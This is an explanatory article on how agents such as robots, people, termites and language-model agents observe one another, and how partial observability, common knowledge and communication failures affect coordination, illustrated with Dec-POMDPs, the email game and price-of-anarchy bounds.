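# Sensing and observability among interacting agents and their effect on coordination

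## What does it mean for one agent to observe another?

Mutual observability is the extent to which agents that share a task or a space can perceive one another's presence, state, actions and intentions. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a termite, a delivery robot, a car or a computer program. Agents perceive one another partly to coordinate, which means choosing actions that fit together when the best action for each depends on what the others do. For example, two people who reach a doorway at the same moment have a small coordination problem, because one of them has to wait but it hardly matters which.

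The same problem takes more forms on a larger task. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated human and a robot doing housework together, and counts the pair as well coordinated when they avoid duplicating work, fit their timing together and divide up the subtasks. Any of this requires information about one agent to reach the other. Each route the information takes is a channel, such as sight, sound, a radio link or footprints in the snow.

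### Presence, state, action and intention

The least an agent can observe about another is that it is there. A robot that knows only this can steer around its neighbour as it would around a chair. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey, places robots that treat others as static or reactive obstacles at the lowest level of its scale, "minimal observability". A robot at the highest level, "full observability", knows every other robot's position, velocity and goal.

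An agent's state is its condition at a given moment, including its position, speed, load and remaining charge. Other agents can usually observe only part of it. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of robots that clear trash from an office building. Each robot perceives the location of other robots within sensor range, but not their battery levels. A robot beside a trash can that is too heavy for one robot may therefore see another approaching without knowing whether that robot has enough charge to help.

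One agent can observe another's actions, meaning what the other is doing now. In the household that Szlatincsán and colleagues simulate, a separate language model controls each of the two agents. While the agents are in the same room, each can receive a short description of what its partner is visibly doing, such as "Picking apple_0". When they are in different rooms, the description is only "Acting in another room", so each agent still knows that it has a partner but not what the partner is doing.

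Intentions are harder to observe because a camera can't record them, so an observer has to infer them from behaviour or be told them by the other agent. Somebody who picks up an apple may be about to wash it, eat it or put it away. Recognising an action is easily mistaken for predicting the next one, so when Szlatincsán and colleagues ask a model to predict its partner's next move, their strict scoring gives no credit for naming the action already in progress. An agent can also move in ways that make its intentions easier or harder to infer. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) treats this as a planning problem in which several onlookers, each with a limited field of view, try to infer an agent's intent.

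### Sensing, messages and traces

One agent can learn the same fact about another in different ways. The trash-collecting robots use direct sensing, in which a robot detects another with its own sensors. The observed robot need not cooperate or even detect that it is being observed, but the sensors cannot pick it up if it is out of range or behind a wall.

Messages can reach agents behind walls and convey things that no sensor would detect, such as a plan. But they depend on the sender and on every link in between. *DecArena* (2026), a test for large teams of language-model agents, shows this dependence clearly. Each agent knows its own tools and the identities of its immediate neighbours in a network. Only one agent receives the user's task, and the others learn of it when another agent forwards them a request. There is no directory of who owns which tool, so the agents must also find out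 who has the one they need.

An agent can also leave a trace in the environment that others find later. Thousands of termite workers build a nest by picking up pellets of soil and dropping them elsewhere. According to *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, a worker's chance of picking up or dropping a pellet at a given spot depends on what it finds there, such as the shape of a growing pillar or a chemical signal from the queen or other workers. A worker can continue the work of termites it has never met. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this principle stigmergy, from the Greek for "mark" and "work". Biologists still disagree about which cue the termites follow.

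Unlike sensing and messages, traces outlast the encounter. *Stigmergic optimal transport* (Krishnan, 2026) describes the environment as a memory distributed across space, which links what one individual did with what another does later. Engineers applied this idea in the termite-inspired TERMES robots, which built three-dimensional structures to a user's design without sending one another explicit messages. *Multi-Agent Coordination Through Stigmergy for Canal Network Formation on Real Terrain* (2026) cites these robots as a precedent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a software example, in which one agent commits code to a repository and another reads and extends it.

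### Observation has a direction

Observation between agents may not be mutual. A cyclist beside a truck sees the truck, for example, but the driver may not see the cyclist. Formal work on groups of agents therefore records observation separately for each ordered pair of agents. In *Verse* (2026), a framework for checking multi-agent scenarios, each agent exposes some of its state variables to others, and which variables it exposes can depend on both the observer and the observed agent.

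Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, write down for every agent the set of agents whose actions it can observe. One of their illustrations has five agents who all observe one another, except that agent 4 cannot observe agent 5. Agent 5 still observes agent 4. They also define two more severe conditions, which recur throughout the literature on lost communication:

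- A blind agent observes nobody else, but others can observe it.
- An isolated agent observes nobody else, and nobody else observes it.

The difference matters because the other agents can see where a blind agent has gone and choose their actions accordingly, but they can only guess where an isolated agent has gone. *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) lists terrain, weather and deliberate jamming among the ordinary causes of such losses. In the paper's model, an agent that has lost sight of the others acts as though they were not there.

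### Two drones and two sites

To see what this assumption does, suppose two survey drones can each photograph one of two sites. The first site is worth 10 and the second 9, and a site counts once however many drones visit it. This counting rule comes from a standard family of models, which Collins, Hill and Brown (2026) use in *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games* to study teams with broken communication. Each drone tries to maximise its own contribution, meaning the value that, as far as it can tell, the team would lose if it visited neither site.

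Suppose each drone sees the other. If both head for the first site, each can see that it adds nothing, since the other already covers that site. Moving to the second site would add 9, so one of them moves. The drones then cover both sites and collect 19.

Now suppose neither sees the other, so both are isolated. Each compares 10 with 9 and flies to the first site. They collect 10, and neither has any reason to change course.

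Both outcomes are Nash equilibria: no agent gains, by its own measure, from changing only its own choice. In the isolated case the words "by its own measure" carry a lot of weight. A drone that moved to the second site would raise the team's total from 10 to 19, but it has no way of knowing that. To express how much a group can lose by settling into an equilibrium instead of following the best joint plan, game theorists divide the value of the worst equilibrium by the best achievable value. The ratio is the price of anarchy, and despite the name a high price is good news. It is 19/19 = 1 when the drones see each other and 10/19, about 0.53, when they do not. (Worst-case bounds over whole families of such problems are a separate matter.)

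One-way sight is enough here. Suppose drone B can see drone A, but A cannot see B. A flies to the site worth 10, B sees this and takes the site worth 9, and the total is again 19. Collins and colleagues generalise this with a procedure that finds the fewest observation links a team needs to maintain a good equilibrium. An agent needs to see another only if the other occupies a more valuable site that the first could also reach. In this example, only B needs to see the other drone, because A already has the more valuable site.

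Real drones would have operators who had agreed beforehand that A takes the first site and B the second. Such an agreement works without any observation, provided that it is common knowledge: both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Even without an agreement, drones that knew they had a partner could do better than drones that ignored the possibility. If each chose the first site with probability 10/19 and the second otherwise, they would collect about 14.3 in total on average. The total of 10 in the isolated case therefore results from each drone being unable to see the other and also acting as if the other did not exist.

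A fixed agreement works because the other drone's choice is the only uncertainty in the example. If the values of the sites change during the flight and each drone learns something different about them, a good plan has to specify what each drone should do after anything it might see, which requires a richer model.

### The standard model of a team with partial observability

The usual one is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It describes a team whose members share one goal but not one view. Its parts are:

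- a set of agents, and for each agent a set of actions;
- a set of states the world can be in, with a starting probability for each;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted;
- for each agent a set of possible observations, and a rule that gives the probability of each combination of observations;
- a single reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions;
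- a horizon, the number of steps over which the team adds up its reward.

An agent perceives other agents through its own observations. Robot A can see where robot B is only if A's observation includes B's position. Each agent must choose its action based only on its own history of observations. A planner may work out all the agents' rules together in advance, so each agent can know how the others will respond to whatever they see, but it does not know what they have seen.

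Researchers often test planning methods on a toy problem called Dec-Tiger, which Oliehoek and colleagues describe. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. At each step an agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen, and an agent that listens hears the tiger behind the wrong door 15% of the time. Opening the tiger's door brings a severe penalty. Opening the treasure door together brings a larger reward than opening it alone. The agents cannot hear each other, and if one opens a door while the other is listening, the listener cannot tell that it happened.

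An agent in this problem has three actions and two possible observations, so it has 3^(2^h − 1) possible plans over h steps. That is 27 plans for two steps and about 14 million for four. The two agents together have about 2 × 10^14 combinations of plans for four steps, and for ten steps the number of combinations has 977 digits.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that deciding whether a team of two or more agents has a plan that earns at least a given reward is NEXP-complete. (The 2013 version is an online copy of a paper from 2000, and the extended journal version of 2002 is the usual reference.) This means the problem is among the hardest in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. No algorithm can therefore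 solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, and the time needed in the worst case is probably doubly exponential, an exponential of an exponential. The large number of possible plans does not establish this by itself, since an algorithm may be able to avoid examining most of them.

A single agent with imperfect sensors can compress everything it has seen into one belief, a probability for each state of the world, and plan from that. A team that pools all its observations can do the same, because it is in effect one agent with many sensors. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that agents who cannot pool their observations generally have no such summary. In Dec-Tiger, an agent that has twice heard the tiger on the left may still be wrong to open the door on the right, because the best action also depends on what its partner is about to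 do, which depends on what the partner has heard.

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) separates the effect of sensing from that of communication. In the paper, free communication means that messages carry no penalty and arrive instantly and without error. The complexity classes in the table run from P (problems solvable in polynomial time) through NP (solutions checkable in polynomial time) and PSPACE (problems solvable with polynomial memory) up to NEXP.

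| What the agents observe | No communication | Free communication |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone observes the full state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together determine the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even together, their observations leave the state uncertain | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No agent observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Planning for a single agent with imperfect sensors is also PSPACE-complete, so free communication removes all of the extra difficulty. If messages have a cost, the problem is NEXP-complete again. In the bottom row, switching off every sensor makes planning easier because the agents have nothing left to respond to, but Pynadath and Tambe expect the team's reward to drop accordingly. The table measures how hard it is to find the best plan, not how good that plan is.

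To find out how much sharing observations improves agents' plans, one has to solve particular problems. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, computed the best plans for Dec-Tiger over ten steps. When the agents kept their observations to themselves, the best plan was worth 15.2 and took 271 seconds to find. When they shared all their observations, it was worth 60.5 and took less than a second to find. Dec-Tiger is a favourable case for sharing, however. On a firefighting problem over five steps, sharing raised the value of the best plan only from −7.07 to −6.98.

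The complexity result also concerns the worst case, and many problems are easier. Oliehoek and colleagues solved a number of them far faster than the bound suggests, although they note that even guaranteeing a plan within a fixed distance of the best is NEXP-complete in general. Special structure helps more. If the agents' observations together determine the state, and no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe, the problem is only NP-complete, according to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011). DeWeese and Qu (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Visibility*, use a different structure, common among moving robots and vehicles, in which agents that are far apart cannot collide and so have little need to see each other for the moment.

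## What must agents know about each other to act together?

An agent in Dec-Tiger would benefit from knowing what its partner has heard, because that determines what the partner will do. The partner is in the same position, so the agent would also benefit from knowing what the partner thinks the agent has heard, and so on. Computer scientists, game theorists and philosophers have asked how far this reasoning must go before agents can safely act together.

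### Two generals and a messenger

The computer scientist Jim Gray posed this question in 1978 as the coordinated attack problem. In the version given by Halpern and Moses (1990) in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, two divisions of an army camp on hilltops above a valley where the enemy is waiting. If both attack at the same time, they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

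General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. A doesn't know whether it arrived, and B will stay put if it did not, so A wants a confirmation before attacking. B sends one. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and B knows that A will stay put without it. B therefore waits for A to confirm the confirmation, and the same doubt passes back to A. (Silence doesn't settle anything either, since a missing reply may mean a lost messenger or a lost general.)

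It might seem that some large number of confirmations would be enough. Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number is:

1. If no message arrives, B knows nothing of the plan, so zero messages are not enough.
2. Assume that k messages are not enough, and suppose that some procedure works with k + 1.
3. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
4. The procedure guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, so the other general must attack even if the last message goes missing.
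5. The last message therefore makes no difference, and k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

Halpern and Moses explain the failure by counting levels of knowledge. When the first message arrives, B knows the plan. When the confirmation arrives, A knows that B knows it. Each delivery adds at most one level, but the generals need infinitely many to be certain of attacking together. The attack must be common knowledge, meaning that if A attacks, A must know that B is attacking, that B knows that A is attacking, and so on without end.

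*Common knowledge revisited* restates Halpern and Moses's theorem that, when messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would be common knowledge without any communication. The attack is not common knowledge at the start, so it never will be. The only procedure that never sends one general in alone is one in which neither ever attacks.

Strictly speaking, better messengers would not solve the problem. Halpern and Moses show that common knowledge requires events that are exactly simultaneous for everyone, which practical computer networks cannot guarantee. They therefore define weaker conditions that networks can meet and that are enough for many tasks, such as one that corresponds to all machines acting within a fixed time of each other.

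### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein describes two players who fail to coordinate even though they can weigh the risk of acting alone, as a sensible general might, instead of insisting on certainty. Each player chooses between a cautious action, A, and a risky one, B, and the state of the world determines which is better. The probabilities below are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, which names the players Lizzi and Joanna. The payoffs are one example of Rubinstein's general pattern, in which a player who chooses B alone loses more than she would gain from success.

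| State | Both choose A | Both choose B | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet (probability 0.51) | 2 each | 0 each | 0 for A, −4 for B |
| Opportunity (probability 0.49) | 0 each | 2 each | 0 for A, −4 for B |

Only Lizzi learns whether there is an opportunity. If there is, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's. Joanna's computer automatically confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Each player sees how many messages her own computer sent, then makes her choice.

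- **Lizzi's computer has sent nothing.** She knows that the state is quiet. A never earns less than B there and may earn much more, so she chooses A.
- **Joanna's computer has sent nothing.** Either the state is quiet, with probability 0.51, or there is an opportunity and the message went missing, with probability 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049. The quiet state is about 99% likely, and Lizzi chooses A in it, so Joanna chooses A.
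- **Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply.** Either her message went missing (probability 0.01) or it arrived and the confirmation went missing (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). It is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, that Joanna received nothing and will choose A. Choosing B would earn Lizzi about −1 on average at best, and A cannot earn less than 0, so she chooses A.
- **Joanna's computer has sent one confirmation and received no reply.** She makes the same calculation about her confirmation and chooses A.

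The last two steps repeat for any number of messages. If there is an opportunity, an average of 99 messages arrive before one is lost. Both players then know about the opportunity, each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. They still both choose A and earn nothing. If messages were perfectly reliable, the opportunity would be common knowledge, and both choosing B would be an equilibrium that earns each player 2.

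Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, but the result doesn't seem to depend on the artificial timing of the messages. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, finds that it also holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players, provided that they never all meet at once.

### Accepting a small risk

The calculation depends on how much a player loses by choosing B alone. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 4, B is worth choosing only if the probability that the other player will choose it is above two thirds. After an unanswered message, that probability is just under one half. If the loss were 1, the required probability would be one third, and Lizzi could choose B after a single unanswered message. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar conclusion for a version in which the players start with equal information. They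 can take the risky action if messages fail rarely enough, and how rarely depends on the payoffs.

Sending fewer messages can also help. Suppose Lizzi's computer sends one message and Joanna's computer never confirms it. Lizzi knows the message has a 99% chance of reaching Joanna. If Joanna chooses B whenever a message arrives, choosing B earns Lizzi 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94 on average. Once Joanna has the message, she has no reason to doubt that Lizzi will choose B. This is an equilibrium, although both players always choosing A is another. In the original game, each confirmation adds a new uncertainty, because its sender doesn't know whether it arrived.

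In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a measure that distinguishes the two cases. An event is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone believes it to that degree, and so on without end. Common knowledge resembles the case p = 1. *Beyond unison*, a 2026 paper on joint music-making, summarises the formal work as showing that common p-belief with p close to 1 supports nearly the same equilibrium behaviour as common knowledge, while a large but finite number of levels of knowledge does not. After Lizzi's single message arrives, the opportunity is common 0.99-belief. In the game with endless confirmations, it never becomes even common 0.5-belief, because each player always thinks it more likely than not that the other is one message behind.

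The generals could use the same approach. If A sends three messengers by separate routes and the enemy catches each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance that all three are caught is 1 in 1,000. A can attack at dawn without waiting for a reply, and B can attack if any messenger arrives. A may still end up attacking alone, which is consistent with Halpern and Moses's proof because the proof rules out only guaranteed coordination. People who meet for lunch or merge onto a motorway rarely have that guarantee either. Whether a risk of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable depends on how harmful it would be for A to attack alone.

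### Seeing each other see

If the generals could stand on the same hilltop, they would not need messengers. A says "dawn", B hears it, A sees B hear it and B sees A seeing this. Halpern and Moses, following the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall, call this copresence and count it among the two basic ways in which a group acquires common knowledge. (The other, membership of a community, comes up below.)

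In one puzzle, Alice and Bob have been playing outside and both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that they are muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was muddy. He didn't know, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and the second time both say yes.

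Before the father spoke, both children knew that at least one of them was muddy. But Alice thought her own forehead might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she didn't know that Bob knew. After her father's remark she did, because Bob heard it in front of her. If the father had told each child the same thing in secret, neither would have learned anything.

For the same reason, two agents can observe the same event and still be unable to act on it together. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the example of residents who peer through their curtains and see someone vandalising the courtyard. Every resident knows about it, but none can count on the others to know. It also matters who can see whom. A cyclist who sees a truck driver's face in the mirror knows that the driver could see her. If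 their eyes meet, both know that they have seen each other.

Do people actually distinguish these cases? Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested this in 2014, in four experiments with 1,033 participants according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes the design. Participants imagined that they were bakers. They could bake dinner rolls for a small, safe profit or hot dog buns for a larger one, but the buns paid off only if a butcher made hot dogs, and the butcher would do so only if the price was high enough. What varied was how the two learned the price:

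| How the news travelled | Share choosing the joint option |
|---|---|
| A messenger told the baker but not the butcher | About 10% |
| The messenger told both, with one or two further levels of knowledge about each other | Just under half |
| A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone | About 90% |

The baker knew the price in every condition, so the experiment isolates the effect of knowing what others know. The two kinds of shared knowledge in the middle row both produced a rate just under half, though they should differ clearly if people simply became more confident with each level. The rate rose sharply when the baker learned that the butcher knew the price, and again when the announcement became public.

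A loudspeaker might also prompt people to act together without their thinking about anyone's beliefs. De Freitas and colleagues point out that corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea at the full moon, responding to a public signal without reasoning. They therefore asked directly about beliefs, using stories in which two people learned of the same event, such as a car crash. When the two had witnessed it in each other's presence, participants' average certainty that the characters knew about the event was 87.7%. For beliefs about beliefs, it was 76.2% at two levels and 72.5% at six. Asked whether beliefs of any depth would be justified, 63.3% said yes. When one character had learned of the crash without the other's knowledge, 23.3% still said yes, mistakenly. People thus treat jointly witnessing an event as grounds for assuming that the other person knows, but sometimes make that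 assumption when it isn't justified.

### Coordinating without any contact

Agents can sometimes coordinate even if they can neither see nor message each other. *From Game Theory to Gossip*, from the Next Big Idea Club, retells the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a couple who lose each other in New York City and cannot get in touch. Knowing each other's tastes is not enough, since he might go to her favourite shop while she goes to his. They need a focal point, an option that stands out to both and that each expects to stand out to the other. In a similar case in an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, both spouses love cappuccino, so each expects the other to be at the coffee bar and they meet there.

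When a group repeatedly faces the same problem, its solution can become a convention. The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions in 1969, in what the encyclopedia's current edition calls the first full philosophical account of common knowledge. Drivers keep to the right because they expect other drivers to do so, and everyone knows that everyone expects it, even if they have never met. This common knowledge comes from belonging to a community. Halpern and Moses give the example of what a red light means among licensed drivers. The equivalent in a computer network is information that engineers put into every machine before it joins. The generals would have had no problem if they had agreed on a time before they went up their hills.

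But a convention supplies only a rule, and agents still have to observe the facts it applies to. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a pedestrian who knows what a red light means doesn't notice that the light is red, crosses, and causes a small traffic jam. Conventions also don't help when agents have learned different ones, or when a situation is too new to have any.

Another weakness of focal points is that they work best when nobody minds which option the group chooses. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2008 that even a minute difference between the players' payoffs can lead to large coordination failures. If two people each slightly prefer a different meeting place, each has to guess whether the other will give way, and they can no longer rely on both choosing the more famous place.

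Agents with no convention may still be able to coordinate if they all observe something about the same environment. *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations* (Vasconcelos and Touri, 2025) models agents that decide whether to take an action that has a downside but becomes more beneficial as more agents take it. Each agent receives its own noisy signal about the state of the world, and the agents exchange no messages. The model suits bacteria that sense their population density through surrounding molecules and switch on a shared behaviour accordingly. The paper establishes conditions under which there is an equilibrium where each agent acts when its signal is on one side of a threshold, but it does not determine how well the agents do compared with agents that could observe the state perfectly.

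### When everyone knows the best plan

Laboratory experiments show that a group can fail even when the best plan is obvious. The classic example is from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds without talking. In each round everyone chose an effort from 1 to 7, and the lowest choice in the group determined what everyone could earn. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, gives the payoff in dollars as:

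0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses effort level 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses level 1, but a player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Any effort level is a Nash equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Participants knew all the rules, so the experiment isolates their uncertainty about one another's choices.

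*Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011) reports that the lowest effort in each of the seven groups never rose above 4 and never stayed above 1 for more than three rounds. In two groups it was 1 in every round.

Group size matters because the more members there are, the surer each must be of every other member before switching. Suppose a group has settled at 1 and one member considers choosing 2. She loses 10 cents if anybody stays at 1 and gains 10 cents if everybody moves, so she should switch only if she thinks it more likely than not that all the others will. With one partner, the threshold is a 50% chance that the partner moves. In a group of 15, each of the 14 others must move with a probability of about 95%, if they decide independently. In the 1990 experiments, pairs who stayed together reached the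 best outcome, but pairs who changed partners every round did not.

These results led many economists to regard coordination failure as common. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) surveyed the experiments that followed in *When and Why?* and concluded that failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Several other teams replicated the slide to the lowest effort under similar conditions, but groups did better when they played more rounds, when the best outcome paid more, or when a high effort cost less. Van Huyck and colleagues themselves found that groups quickly reached the best outcome once it cost nothing to choose a higher effort than the others. So the 1990 result is robust for large groups with a lot to lose and little feedback, but it is much weaker evidence about other groups.

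Public advice also helps in some cases. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit gave participants written advice to choose the highest effort. In one condition everyone knew that everyone had the same advice, and in another an assistant also read it aloud. In groups that stayed together, the advice solved the problem only when the assistant read it aloud. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups between rounds, reading it aloud was not enough, and only a bonus worked.

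Van Huyck's groups were also handicapped by learning only the lowest effort after each round. Somebody who had chosen 7 and saw a lowest effort of 1 could not tell whether one person had held the group back or everyone else had. Brandts and Cooper tested how much this matters in *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations* (2004, published in a journal in 2006). Groups of four "employees" played 30 rounds, choosing an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 in each. Each employee earned 200 points per round, minus 5 for every unit of their own effort, plus a bonus for every unit of the group's lowest effort. The bonus was 6 in the first ten rounds, low enough for most groups to get stuck at a low effort, and 10 from then on. Nine groups saw all four efforts after each round, and ten saw only the lowest.

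The incentives were identical in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of seeing other people's actions. When the bonus rose, many participants in both conditions raised their effort at once. The lowest effort also rose in both conditions in the first round after the change, but then it levelled off in the groups that saw only the lowest effort and kept rising in the groups that saw everyone's effort.

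Most of the difference came from leaders, Brandts and Cooper's term for participants whose effort in the previous round was above the group's lowest. Laggards, whose effort had equaled the lowest, behaved much the same in both conditions and raised their effort slightly on average. Leaders tended to lower theirs, but their average cut was 75% larger when they saw only the lowest effort than when they saw everyone's. A leader who can see two others working hard and one holding back has a reason to wait for that person. If leaders see only the lowest effort, they may be the only ones working hard, and they have to pay for the extra effort in each round they spend finding out whether others will join them.

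Brandts and Cooper also ran the experiment in reverse, with a bonus of 10 for twenty rounds and then 6. They expected full information to protect a group when the bonus fell, since members could see that others were still working hard. Seeing everyone's effort helped groups in the early rounds but made no significant difference to how they reacted to the cut, because groups that had learned to coordinate mostly kept doing so in both conditions.

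## How much is lost when agents cannot see what others are doing?

Brandts and Cooper's experiment measured the value of information about others in one task with one set of payoffs. For tasks like the one with two drones and two sites, game theorists have worked out the largest possible loss. This maximum depends on how many agents lose sight of the others, whether the others can still see them, and what each agent tries to maximise. In less orderly tasks, the loss has no such limit, even if the agent that drops out of view hardly matters.

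### Covering games

A covering game consists of sites, each with a value, and agents, each of which can reach some of the sites. Every agent visits one site or stays at home. The team's total is

W = the sum of the values of all sites that at least one agent visits

This is the counting rule from the drone example. It gives the game diminishing returns, meaning that the more sites the other agents cover, the less one more agent can add. Mathematicians call a total with this property submodular. Practical examples include placing sensors and assigning targets.

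A designer also has to decide what each agent should maximise. A common choice is the marginal-contribution utility, which the two drones used:

utility of agent i = W with everyone's choices − W if agent i had stayed at home

If an agent gains 3 by changing sites, the team's total also rises by 3, because the subtracted term in the formula doesn't depend on where that agent goes. The best plan for the team is therefore always an equilibrium.

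A blind agent acts as though nobody else were there, so its utility is the value of its own site. It goes to the most valuable site it can reach, whatever the others do. An isolated agent does the same, and the others also leave it out of their calculations.

### The worst equilibrium with full observation

Agents that see everything can still settle on a poor outcome. Take the two sites worth 10 and 9 again, but suppose drone A can reach both and drone B can reach only the site worth 10. The best plan is for B to go to the site worth 10 and A to the site worth 9, for a total of 19.

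If A reaches the site worth 10 before B leaves home, B would add nothing by going there, so it stays home. A would get 9 instead of 10 by moving, so it stays too. The total is 10, and neither drone can gain by changing only its own choice. The ratio is 10/19, about 0.53, the same as for the two isolated drones earlier. If the lesser site were worth almost 10, the ratio would be almost 1/2.

It cannot fall below 1/2 in any covering game with full observation. Hill and colleagues trace this limit to a 2002 paper by A. Vetta. Let E be the total in some equilibrium and O the total under the best plan:

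1. Imagine that every agent could visit its equilibrium site and its best-plan site at once. The total would be at least O, because extra visits never reduce it.
2. Because of diminishing returns, this imaginary total exceeds E by no more than the sum of the utilities that the agents would get if each, on its own, switched to its best-plan site.
3. In an equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so the excess is no more than the sum of the agents' present utilities.
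4. That sum is at most E, because a site counts towards an agent's utility only if the agent is alone there.
5. O is therefore at most 2E.

Step 3 depends on observation. It works only if each agent compares its options given where the others really are.

### When nobody sees anybody

Suppose ten drones can all reach a shared site worth 1, and each also has a private site worth 0.95 that only it can reach. The best plan sends one drone to the shared site and nine to their private sites, for a total of 1 + 9 × 0.95 = 9.55. Drones that see each other reach this total, since a drone that finds another at the shared site does better by leaving for its private site.

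If all ten drones are blind, each chooses the shared site, worth 1, over its private site, worth 0.95. Their total is then 1, about 10% of the best possible total. With n drones and private sites worth almost 1, this fraction is close to 1/n.

Gharesifard and Smith (2017), in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information*, give a short proof that n blind agents always collect at least 1/n of the best plan's value. Each blind agent picks a site worth at least as much as the one the best plan would give it, and the team collects at least the value of any one agent's site. So none of the n sites in the best plan is worth more than the team's total, E, and the best plan's value, O, is at most nE.

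With two agents, 1/n equals 1/2, so blindness doesn't change the worst case. The gap widens as the team grows, so a team of 100 that sees everything always gets at least half of the best total, while a blind team of 100 may get only 1% of it.

### When some agents lose sight of the others

Grimsman, Seaton and colleagues (2020), in *The Cost of Denied Observation in Multiagent Submodular Optimization*, study teams in which only some agents are blind or isolated. In one example, five agents can all reach a shared site worth 5, and each has a private site, worth 1, 3, 2, 4 and 6 for agents 1 to 5, respectively. The table gives the best plan and then the worst equilibrium under each condition.

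| Situation | Agents at the shared site | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 1 | 20 |
| Everyone sees everyone | 4 | 17 |
| Agents 3, 4 and 5 are blind | 3 and 4 | 15 |
| Agents 3, 4 and 5 are isolated | 2, 3 and 4 | 12 |
| Agents 3, 4 and 5 stay at home | 2 | 6 |

When agents 3 and 4 are blind, both prefer the shared site to their own. Agent 2 can see them there, so it stays at its private site. When they are isolated, agent 2 thinks the shared site is empty and joins them. Agent 5 goes to its private site whether or not it can see, because that site is worth 6 to it and the shared site is worth 5.

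The last row describes agents that have stopped working. No lower limit applies to that case, because a missing agent may have been the only one able to reach a valuable site. A team usually loses less when it cannot observe a member than when that member stops working.

Grimsman and colleagues also derive the lowest possible ratio for n agents of which k are blind or isolated. With the marginal-contribution utility it is:

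- 1/(1 + k) if at least one of the k agents is blind rather than isolated, or 1/n if k = n;
- 1/(2 + k) or 1/n, whichever is larger, if all k are isolated.

For a team of ten, this gives:

| Agents that have lost sight of the others | At least one is blind | All are isolated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| 8 | 1/9 | 1/10 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

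At the bottom of the table, these bounds equal the earlier 1/n. If nine of ten agents are isolated, the tenth has nobody to see, so all ten are in effect isolated and the proof for blind teams applies.

One blind agent, which can't see the others, leaves the worst case at 1/2, the same as with full observation, but one isolated agent, which the others can't see either, lowers it to 1/3. For example, a third drone, C, joins the pair above. All three drones can reach the site worth 10. A and C each also have a private site worth 9, and B has none, so the best total is 28. C can't see the others and goes to the site worth 10. If A can see C there, A goes to its private site and the total is 19. If A can't see C, A may also settle at the site worth 10 while B stays at home, and the total is 10. When the private sites are worth almost 10, the totals in these two cases are about 2/3 and 1/3 of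 the best total.

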